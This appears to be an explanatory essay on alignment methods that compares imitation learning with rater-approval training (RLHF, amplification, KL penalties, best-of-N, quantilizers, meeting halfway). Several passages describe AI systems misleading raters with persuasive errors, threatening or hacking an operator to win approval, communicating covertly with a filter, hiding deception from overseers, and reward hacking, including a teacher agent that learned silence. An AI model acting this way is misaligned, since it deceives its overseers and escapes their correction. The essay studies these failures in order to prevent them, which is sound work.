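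Gudibande and colleagues trained small models only to imitate ChatGPT. On factual questions, these models could impress crowdworkers without matching ChatGPT's knowledge. Training by imitation therefore does not necessarily prevent persuasive errors if the model is too weak to copy the facts along with the style.

Raters are easier to mislead when they judge long passages and computer programs. Wen and colleagues found that their models learned to get more wrong answers accepted by hurried raters. The study did not measure how well these models could imitate people, so we can place them in the half of the table where ratings are dangerous, but not in a particular row.

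Chess is different because the rules determine who wins. Zhang and colleagues' small models could imitate players well, and a persuasive explanation could not have changed the result of a game. A developer can therefore train on the result without a rater.

Apart from the small, specialised chess models, the models in these examples had at most 13 billion parameters and date from 2020 to 2024. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable and know many facts that the earlier models lacked. Kaplan and colleagues also showed in 2026 that better fine-tuning can teach a model missing facts with little loss of its other knowledge. Both changes should make imitation work for more tasks. But capable models also write longer reports and larger programs, which take people longer to check. In 2026, both objectives probably work tolerably well for short, familiar tasks, while the rater is probably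 the main weakness for long expert work.

### A predictor that knows what the rater will say

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano considers a machine so much smarter than its overseer, Hugh, that it can predict exactly what he will say. If Hugh picks the best action, rates it 1 and rates every other action 0, the machine takes the action he picked, so maximising his approval means following his instructions. An imitator trained to take the action Hugh would tell it to take does the same thing, so the two objectives lead to the same behaviour when the predictor is this strong.

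The two objectives produce the same answer only if Hugh picks his action without being influenced by the machine's proposal. If he reads the proposal first, a machine that can predict exactly what he will say can also predict which proposals would mislead him. In the tenant example, Hugh might choose B when left to himself but prefer D once he has read it. A maximiser would then give D and an imitator would give B, even though both predict Hugh perfectly.

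A developer can remove this difference by changing what the rating measures. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a person could rate an answer by how close it is to the one they would have given before seeing it. In the limit, maximising that rating leads to the same result as imitation, but it also gives up the benefit of raters recognising answers better than their own.

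### A predictor that is unsure

The machine usually cannot predict exactly what Hugh will say. In Christiano's bridge example, it estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it crosses if Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0. It would still cross if the chance were 49%, because these ratings lead it to choose the action most likely to be right, regardless of how bad a mistake would be.

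Imitation does hardly any better. Hugh knows the state of the bridge and crosses whenever it will hold. An ideal imitator without this information can match only how often he crosses. It therefore crosses at random in 99% of trials and is on a collapsing bridge in 0.99% of them, compared with 1% for the machine that always crosses.

Christiano suggests two repairs to the ratings. Hugh can judge the decision by what the machine knew at the time, and give crossing a high rating only if the machine knew that the bridge was safe. He can also give a collapse a very low rating, as described earlier. Suppose that a safe crossing earns 1, staying off earns $1-c$, and a collapse earns $-L$. If the chance of collapse is $p$, the machine crosses only when

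$$(1-p)-pL>1-c,\quad\text{or}\quad p(1+L)<c.$$

With $c=0.1$ and $L=1{,}000$, it crosses only if the chance of collapse is below about 1 in 10,000. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both repairs, which is easier if Hugh understands the machine's reasoning and the possibilities it is considering.

A machine that predicts Hugh better needs these repairs less. If it could predict what Hugh would say about the bridge, it could infer from his answer whether the bridge would hold. Better prediction therefore reduces errors caused by uncertainty, but it may increase the danger of manipulation if Hugh rates proposals after reading them.

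A machine can also be wrong about how well it knows Hugh. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes require the machine to consult him even if it correctly knows what he wants. A machine trained this way would also ask for guidance when it mistakenly thinks it knows what he wants.

### Strength relative to the overseer

Whether a predictor can mislead its rater depends on the rater as well as the predictor. A predictor that misleads a rater who has three minutes might not mislead one who has a day and a search engine. A developer who wants to keep using ratings as the predictor improves can therefore try to improve the rater at the same rate.

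In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests that the machine itself could help by advising Hugh on how to define a better overseer, advising him while he rates, or overseeing a more powerful successor. He also suggests that Hugh could in principle think in depth about each of the billions of small decisions a machine makes every second, and that the resulting machine could be much smarter than Hugh.

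Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns this into a procedure. One learner proposes an action, and in a small fraction of cases a second learner decides whether to challenge it. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the decision to challenge. The operator can use other machines of the same kind to look for faults in the proposal.

The procedure depends on three conditions, which Christiano calls explicability, efficacy and soundness. Explicability requires the machines to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. Efficacy requires that the operator, with the assistants' help, can judge those explanations as if the operator were as smart as the machines. Soundness requires that no machine learns to earn a high score by undermining the evaluation. Explicability is demanding even for ordinary machines. It is much easier to train a drone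 on how well it flies than to train it to explain to a person why a particular motor movement was right.

Christiano was least certain about soundness. If a machine tries to deceive the operator, another machine might expose the deception. But a threat to the operator, or an attack on the operator's computer, could produce approval before any other machine could object. The operator can learn from failed attacks and correct the weaknesses they reveal, but for some kinds of attack even a few failures would be too many. Christiano had earlier recommended passing every output through a slightly less intelligent filter, but he withdrew the recommendation after realising that the cleverer machines might covertly communicate with the filter.

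He lists imitation as one possible way to deal with machines that could manipulate much less intelligent users. But he points out that researchers had used imitation mainly where it happened to work well. They had not explored it for tasks where machines surpass people or can succeed only in a very inhuman way, which are the tasks where a developer worried about manipulation would most need it.

### Two forms of amplification

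*Amplification* relies on an overseer who gets help from copies of the model. Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers a question with access to a model $M$. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. A person could split this into smaller questions, such as which climates they like, what flights cost and whether their passport is ready, and pass each one to a model trained to imitate them doing small tasks. The person then combines the answers.

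In *imitative amplification*, the developer trains the model to give the answers that a person gives with a model's help. The improved model then helps the person answer harder questions, and the developer trains the model on those answers too. A model can replace the person in some training rounds, for example when it is confident, which reduces the human work.

The amount of work behind each answer grows quickly. Suppose the original model imitates one unaided person, and that in every later round the person asks the current model three questions. After $k$ rounds, the model imitates the combined work of

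$$1+3+3^2+\dots+3^k$$

people. After ten rounds this is 88,573 people, or about ten years of continuous work if each would have spent an hour. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process approaches an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

An imitator could perform far better than any unaided person if the demonstrators it copies use AI systems themselves. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* makes this point in response to researchers who had ignored imitation because they thought it could never exceed human ability. Christiano suspected that this approach could make full use of whatever AI abilities were available, but he called this a big open question.

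Imitative amplification can solve a hard problem only if people can break it into parts that they and the model can handle. Hubinger says that a tree of people might be unable to reproduce sudden insight, for example. He expects imitation of human language to be competitive for thinking tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Small errors could also accumulate. If each simulated person in the ten-round example answers one in 100,000 questions wrongly, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, about 59% of final answers are wrong. The error rate could be much lower if the simulated people notice bad sub-answers.

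In *approval-based amplification*, the model writes its own answer and is rewarded when the assisted person approves of it. If people can recognise good ideas more easily than they can produce them, the model might find arguments that no person would have thought of. For the same reason, it might find arguments that sound good but are wrong. Hubinger thinks developers would soon notice bad ideas that fail quickly when tried. If bad ideas took a long time to fail, approval training could look much better than imitation while producing worse results.

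The approval-based form also has a more complicated limit. HCH contains only people, so what it does depends on how they answer and consult each other. In the approval-based version, people consult models, each trained to win the approval of another assisted person. Hubinger thinks it is quite difficult to guarantee that this tree of people and models is safe, because models throughout it might be gaming the approval they receive. A model trained this way might also become more likely to hide facts during a safety check, or it might give the overseer more useful information, which would improve the checks.

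### When the overseer outgrows the model

The argument for imitative amplification assumes that the model can imitate the person it is helping. HCH is the limit for an infinitely large model, but a real model has a fixed number of parameters. Each round of amplification adds work that the model has to reproduce in a single answer, so eventually the assisted person will be able to do things that the model cannot copy. Christiano's argument in *Against mimicry* matters most then, even if the model could imitate an unaided person perfectly.

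Suppose the assisted person plans a holiday by comparing hundreds of current flights, and in 5% of cases reports that no suitable flight exists. A model that cannot make the comparison can still copy the reports of failure exactly, and it can copy the layout of the successful plans and fill in invented prices. A user would want this model to write a rough plan that admits which prices are guesses. The assisted person has no reason to write such a plan, but a rater could reward it.

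Christiano later moved from the imitative form of amplification towards the approval-based one, partly because of this difficulty. The overseer could instead simplify the demonstrations, as a teacher does for a beginner, and make them harder only once the model can imitate the simpler ones.

Switching from imitation to approval brings back the danger that training will find weaknesses in the overseer's judgement. With imitation, the overseer searches for good answers and the model only copies the result, so training doesn't search for answers the overseer will rate highly. An overseer who knows the situation can also choose to search cautiously, whereas a training algorithm applies the same limits everywhere.

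However, imitation also needs a reliable overseer who does not fall for persuasive errors. An assisted person also compares many possible answers, and may choose one that exploits a weakness in their judgement. Amplification repeats this search throughout the tree, and the model then learns to imitate the bad choice.

The overseer may not be stronger than the model either. In one version of imitative amplification, the assisted person acts as the overseer and periodically inspects the model for signs of deception. Hubinger notes that this overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate. The model could still become stronger than those systems if it finds a more compact way to do what they do. Even a stronger overseer might miss a deception if hiding one turns out to be easier than detecting it.

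### Strong models with weak supervisors

If the supervisor does fall behind, the outcome depends on whether a strong model copies the supervisor's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the larger one recovered:

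$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student would have scored 80% with correct labels, the result is one half. If the student perfectly imitated its supervisor, the result would be zero.

The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions. Larger students also agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. A likely explanation is that the student had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to show which task to do.

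Training a reward model on weak labels worked much less well. Without extra techniques, it usually recovered no more than about a tenth of the gap. This seriously limits satisfaction training, which would need the strong reward model to judge responses better than its weak supervisor can.

Burns and colleagues also warned that people's errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Pretraining on human text exposes a model to human mistakes many times, but it would have done little to teach GPT-4 the particular mistakes of a GPT-2-level model. A strong model may therefore avoid a weak model's odd errors but still reproduce errors that many people share. Many of the largest models tested on *TruthfulQA* reproduced such shared errors.

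## Can one training method combine imitation and ratings?

The usual form of RLHF combines the two objectives by maximising a rating minus a penalty for moving away from an imitator. Some other methods draw responses from the imitator and keep the well-rated ones, while in others the demonstrator adapts to what the predictor can do.

### Maximising ratings close to an imitator

Suppose for now that the imitator is perfect, so that the reference predictor is $h$, the distribution of people's responses. The objective is

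$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h).$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit into one sum:

$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{h(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not add up to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{h(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

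The objective then becomes $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $p=p^*$.

The best predictor therefore multiplies the human probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response is rated $\beta$ higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. When $\beta$ is very large, differences in rating hardly matter and the result is imitation. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the highest-rated response gets almost all the probability and the result is satisfaction. The table applies the formula to the four answers to the tenant.

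| $\beta$ | A (short, correct) | B (full, correct) | C (common mistake) | D (persuasive, false) | Mean rating | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 49.9% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 50.3% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 88.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 0.92 | 0.56 |
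| Near zero | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

At $\beta=0.1$, B's lead of 0.3 over A multiplies its relative probability by 20. D's lead of 0.05 over B multiplies its relative probability by only 1.6, which makes little difference because people give D 200 times less often than B. At $\beta=0.01$, the same lead multiplies it by 148, and the predictor does slightly worse than plain imitation. The rating rises in every row, so we couldn't tell from ratings alone that $\beta$ should be about 0.05.

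The best $\beta$ also depends on how much harm D does. If D's true quality were −100, the predictor at $\beta=0.1$ would average 0.13, compared with 0.47 for the imitator, and no value of $\beta$ would noticeably improve on imitation.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret $p^*$ as the result of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The prior is the imitator's distribution, and $e^{r/\beta}$ measures how strongly the rating indicates that a response is acceptable.

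A program could carry out the update by drawing answers from the imitator and rejecting some of them. Subtracting 0.95 from every rating leaves $p^*$ unchanged and makes each factor at most 1, so the program can use the factor as the probability of accepting an answer. At $\beta=0.1$, it accepts D every time, B 61% of the time, A 3% and C 0.15%, and the accepted answers follow the distribution in the table. Overall, it accepts about one draw in seven, but only one in 426 at $\beta=0.01$. Training a predictor to match $p^*$ avoids the repeated drawing.

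On this reading, the KL penalty helps to define the target distribution, and training is one way to approach it. A developer who wanted to ban curse words, for example, could choose a different target, one that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Korbak and colleagues also point to a training method that measures the divergence from its target in the opposite direction. This method is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gives comparable results. They conclude that RLHF works because it approaches a sensible target distribution, not because it maximises a reward.

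The Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues also say it does not yet explain why the expected rating grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in an earlier RLHF experiment. That pattern does arise in one simple case, where ratings of the imitator's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best predictor for a given $\beta$ then gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in rating at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

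A commenter in the online discussion *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* doubts that the original distribution deserves this special status. A developer who wants ten different answers could reward variety directly, and the commenter says staying close to web text "feels like more of a hack".

### Where the penalty helps little

A developer can also limit the divergence by stopping training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often adds little to early stopping. In the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the predicted rating at a given KL divergence but not the gold score.

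The penalty can fail completely if rating errors are sometimes enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, a predictor can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the model it started from. For example, suppose the imitator gives a useless response once in a trillion times and the reward model scores it at a million. A predictor that gives this response once in a thousand times raises its expected score by 1,000, but its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.02. An error of that size is possible because a reward model's scores have no fixed ceiling, unlike a person's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

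The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better. They warn that future sources of reward may be different. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in a rare response much more severely. One version of it is

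$$\log\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2}{h(y)}.$$

In the one-in-a-trillion example, this version gives a penalty of about 14 instead of 0.02. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence prevents the reward from growing without limit under a broad class of heavy-tailed errors.

### Selecting from the imitator's samples

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the imitator and keeps the highest-rated one, so the imitator needs no further training. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, if there are no ties, the chosen response is rated higher than a new draw with probability $N/(N+1)$, which is 90% when $N = 9$. This is because the new draw is equally likely to hold any rank among the $N+1$ responses, and it wins only if it ranks first.

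The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, is only an upper bound, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). It can be well above the true divergence when the imitator has few responses to choose from. If the imitator splits its answers evenly between two responses, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many draws the program makes, while the formula's value keeps growing.

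Soft best-of-N also draws $N$ responses, but picks one at random with weights $e^{r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the resulting distribution approaches $p^*$ as $N$ grows, and that the KL divergence between them falls in proportion to $1/N$. So a developer can approximate the optimum of RLHF without reinforcement learning.

A small $N$ may even be safer than the exact optimum. A program that selects from $N$ draws cannot give any response more than $N$ times as often as the imitator does. With ten draws, it gives D at most 1% of the time, even at $\beta=0.01$, where the exact optimum gives D 43% of the time.

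Selection requires $N$ attempts for every answer. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning the predictor on the selected answers, so that it gives similar answers in one attempt. The predictor is then imitating filtered data, and the ratings affect its training only through the choice of examples.

Some recent methods correct the scores before choosing a response. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines versions of best-of-N that add a penalty term, and explains that this has the same effect as letting an adversary alter the rewards, so the chosen response must still look good if its score is somewhat wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that is larger for more unusual responses, because the reward model is least reliable on those. In the tenant example, such a penalty would lower D's score, but it would also lower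 the score of an excellent answer that few people think of.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give lower ratings to responses when its predictions may be wrong. Predictors trained on the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty learned to produce responses that it overrated. With the pessimistic model, the predictor did better without the penalty than with it, even though it ended far from the imitator it started as, so distance from the imitator is not harmful in itself. But a pessimistic reward model can only correct errors in predicting the rater, not any mistakes the rater makes.

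### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a related method with a firm limit on harm. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions a person might take by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, weighted by how often people take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer uses the top 10%.

In the tenant example, the top tenth of human answers consists of all the Ds, which are 0.1% of all answers, and the rest are Bs. The quantilizer therefore gives D 1% of the time and B 99%, for a mean true quality of 0.89. If it uses only the top hundredth, it gives D 10% of the time and mean true quality falls to 0.82. If it uses only the top thousandth, it always gives D.

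A quantilizer that uses the top fraction $t$ never takes an action more than $1/t$ times as often as people do. If $c(y)\ge 0$ is the harm done by action $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}[c].$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the human distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. No other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the most important part of Taylor's work. The guarantee suits a developer who can specify a safe way of acting but knows nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative.

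The limit is useful only if ordinary human actions are very safe. If people take a disastrous action once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer might take it once in 100,000. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each of three steps separately can be up to 1,000 times as likely as people to carry out a harmful three-step plan. But a quantilizer does have an advantage over a machine that accepts any sufficiently good action. Such a machine might count building an unrestricted maximiser as good enough, whereas a quantilizer will rarely build one if people almost never do.

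Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a quantilizer as an imitator that copies only the best-scoring demonstrations, and works out when this is the right compromise. True quality is the score plus a hidden part that the score omits. If the hidden part can only lower quality, and it lowers the average human action by at most $k$, the quantilizer's true quality is at least

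$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{score}]-\frac{k}{t}.$$

In the tenant example only D has a hidden part, −0.85, so $k=0.00085$. With $t=0.1$ the formula gives $0.9005-0.0085=0.892$, which is exactly the quantilizer's true quality.

The advantage disappears if the score can also underrate actions. If it can underrate them by any amount but overrate them only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrations might then include a terrible action and a wonderful one whose effects cancel on average, and any change in how often the machine takes them could make the average outcome worse.

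Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using human attempts as demonstrations. In the first, a car was meant to reach a finishing line, but the score rewarded moving right (901 attempts). In the second, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning (3,835 attempts). In the third, a pinball game, players could raise the score with an unwanted trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers (380 attempts).

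Agents trained only to maximise the score exploited it in every environment, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of attempts also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball, so it didn't predict the success at hopping. Filtering shrinks the dataset, and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

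### When the imitator is imperfect

The guarantees so far assume that the reference distribution matches how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty becomes unreliable when the reference is a model that has learned to approximate people. Imitation training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(p\|h)$. The near-perfect imitator described earlier gives a disastrous response that no person would give once in 1,000 times. If it is the reference, the trained predictor can give that response equally often without any penalty, and one time in ten with a divergence from the reference of only 0.37.

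Cohen and colleagues' main argument is about new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could explain the human data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts actions that maximise the reward. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so if the addition takes 30 bits, the longer one keeps at least $2^{-30}$ of the shorter one's weight, about one part in a billion.

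A predictor that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore has a divergence of at most about $30\ln 2$, or 21, from the imitator. The divergence does not grow the longer the predictor maximises, because after the switch the imitator assigns high probability to the same behaviour continuing. The penalty can therefore stay moderate even if the people the predictor was meant to resemble would never behave that way.

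More human data helps surprisingly little. It makes the remaining new events more complex to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem with self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was a separate sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each of the student's replies was. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent ignored it after finding a good enough strategy, while a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20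 for the whole conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either, and the agent removed blank lines to fit in more of these empty exchanges. It used most of its budget at the start, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the teacher played by unmodified Mixtral to the agent 85% of the time when the agent's budget was 10, and 89% when it was 20.

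Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour the imitator shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers answers a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. They have no count to confirm this, but if they are right, the agent was further from people than from the imitator. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, and the researchers advise developers to watch the total.

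The experiment supports the claim that a model can adopt a simple, unhuman pattern and incur only a small KL penalty, but it doesn't show a capable agent waiting for a new event and then taking control. The theorem proves only that such a strategy exists within the KL budget, not that training would find it, and it concerns an idealised imitator that no one can build. A developer who reads the transcripts would notice the silent teacher at once, but might miss a strategy carried out in ordinary prose. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain a model's long-term plans.

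Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator described earlier as the reference instead. It asks for help when it is unsure and, under its assumptions, never gives an action more probability than people do. A predictor's divergence from this imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. However, the predictor must sometimes ask for help, and the restriction may keep it from the best superhuman solutions. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues think that training several models in parallel might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

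Changing the measure of distance does not by itself solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation, a predictor can move a fixed amount of probability to the top-rated response no matter how rare it is. With a limit of 0.1, D would rise from 0.1% to 10.1% of answers even if the reference imitated people perfectly.

### Meeting halfway

The methods above leave the human demonstrations as they are. In his Arbital post on mimicry, Christiano suggests changing the demonstrations so that a limited predictor can copy them, which he calls *meeting halfway*. Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI system being trained, and Eva is a model that predicts which of them produced a piece of work. Arthur is trained to produce work that looks like Hugh's, and Hugh tries to make his work look like Arthur's while always completing the task.

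In the block-stacking example, Eva would notice that fast stacking identifies Hugh. Hugh would slow down to avoid detection, and the robot, which can stack only slowly, could then earn a good score. The tenant's adviser could do the same for a predictor that cannot write A or B, by looking for the best answer that the predictor could also give. The adviser would refer the tenant to the free advice service, which no person had suggested before, and the predictor would learn this answer by imitation, without ratings. Gekhman and colleagues changed human answers in a similar way when they replaced facts a model did not know with "I don't know".

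*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the machine, cannot learn to do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then wastes his effort trying to get stars and scores very few points, although he could have matched the person's score in other ways. If the person sees Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, Arthur can learn the rest of the game.

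The method can teach whatever Hugh and Arthur can both do in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. Christiano calls this the *intersection* of their abilities, and it may be much smaller than either player's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. More exactly, training fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one with no method Hugh can learn and the other with no method Arthur can learn. AI assistants can enlarge the intersection. For instance, a person could steer a game character by giving an assistant instructions such as "move to point X", so that the character's movements look like a machine's.

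Eva has to recognise success, or Arthur could pass for Hugh while failing at the task. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. If Eva is a simple classifier, he might read the rule directly, but if she is a neural network, he may need explanations or a lot of trial and error. The developer also has to keep Eva and Arthur at roughly equal strength, which is a known difficulty in adversarial training.

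Christiano accepts these demands because, as in other kinds of imitation, only Hugh searches for ways to achieve the task. Hugh would be very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, she will attribute it to Arthur. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions. The developer can also block any action that Eva thinks Arthur probably produced.

Once Arthur is trained, Hugh needs to take part only in the rare decisions that the counterfactual loop described earlier selects for review.

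### Adversarial imitation

If Hugh stops adapting, the game becomes *adversarial imitation*, in which the demonstrations are fixed and a predictor learns to produce outputs that a classifier can't distinguish from them. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* traces the same structure in a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. At each step, their program finds a scoring rule that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far, and the learner looks for a strategy that scores well under it. Comparing the expert with all past strategies keeps the scoring rule and the learner from cycling through the same choices. Although the learner uses reinforcement learning, it still imitates. It cannot outperform the expert, and it copies every quirk that the scoring rules can measure.

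Adversarial training can reveal failures that log-probability hides. In an example on Arbital, people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, so the classifier can identify an imitator that cannot solve them just by checking the grid. The weakness of adversarial training is that it does not penalise differences the classifier cannot detect. If people produce drawings of cats, an imitator could produce similar drawings with hidden messages. Training on log-probability gives no incentive to add these messages, because it scores the predictor only on what people drew.

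Recent work on robots and simulated agents combines the two kinds of imitation with reinforcement learning. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses adversarial training that starts from an ordinary imitator. Its upper bound on the learner's average shortfall includes a term proportional to the KL divergence of the expert from the starting model, so a better initial imitator leaves less for the adversarial stage to correct.

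A developer can also obtain a reward from an imitator without training a classifier, by running the formula for $p^*$ backwards:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that does not depend on }y.$$

An action then earns a high reward if the imitator takes it more often than the reference model does. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) builds on such a reward to improve imitation-trained models by reinforcement learning. Because raters don't contribute to this reward, it cannot correct a mistake that the demonstrators always make.

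### Teachers that adapt to their students

Several experiments test a central idea of meeting halfway, that a demonstrator should take account of what the learner can copy. Most use a machine as the teacher. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), a teacher with full information crossed a maze of lava. Its student could not distinguish lava from safe ground, so it failed to copy the teacher's path, even with DAgger's corrections. A teacher trained to be easy to imitate went around the maze. In a robot arm task where the student saw through a camera, a teacher trained the same way learned to keep the arm from blocking the student's view of a drawer handle.

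*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, calls a teacher imitable if it meets two conditions. The teacher must take the same action in situations that look the same to the student, and its behaviour must leave enough margin for the student to succeed despite errors. The competitors traced each of the student's failures to a breach of one of these conditions. For example, the teacher sometimes paused for up to 25 steps while the student looked only 8 steps ahead, so the student stalled. The teacher also always gripped a peg in exactly the right place, so it never showed how to recover from a poor grip. The student gripped the peg a few millimetres off and missed the slot. The competitors corrected such failures by changing the teacher, without altering the student's behaviour at run time.

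*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) varied how much of its surroundings a simulated learner could see. A teacher that estimated the learner's field of view and chose a demonstration to suit it did better than teachers that ignored the learner. This advantage depended on an accurate model of the learner, and any demonstration worked for learners that could see everything.

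People can adapt their demonstrations to a learner too. In the experiments of *Showing versus Doing*, participants took different paths when teaching a task than when simply doing it. They favoured teaching paths that made the goal clearer to an observer, but they did not adjust them to stay within the learner's abilities.

Nobody in these experiments tried to fool a classifier, as Hugh does, so the experiments don't show whether people could learn to imitate a machine well enough for the full game to work. Christiano notes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers already adapt to their systems informally, by choosing tasks and methods that the systems can copy. He wanted to make this process explicit partly to find out whether it would still work once AI systems became more sophisticated and human involvement more costly.
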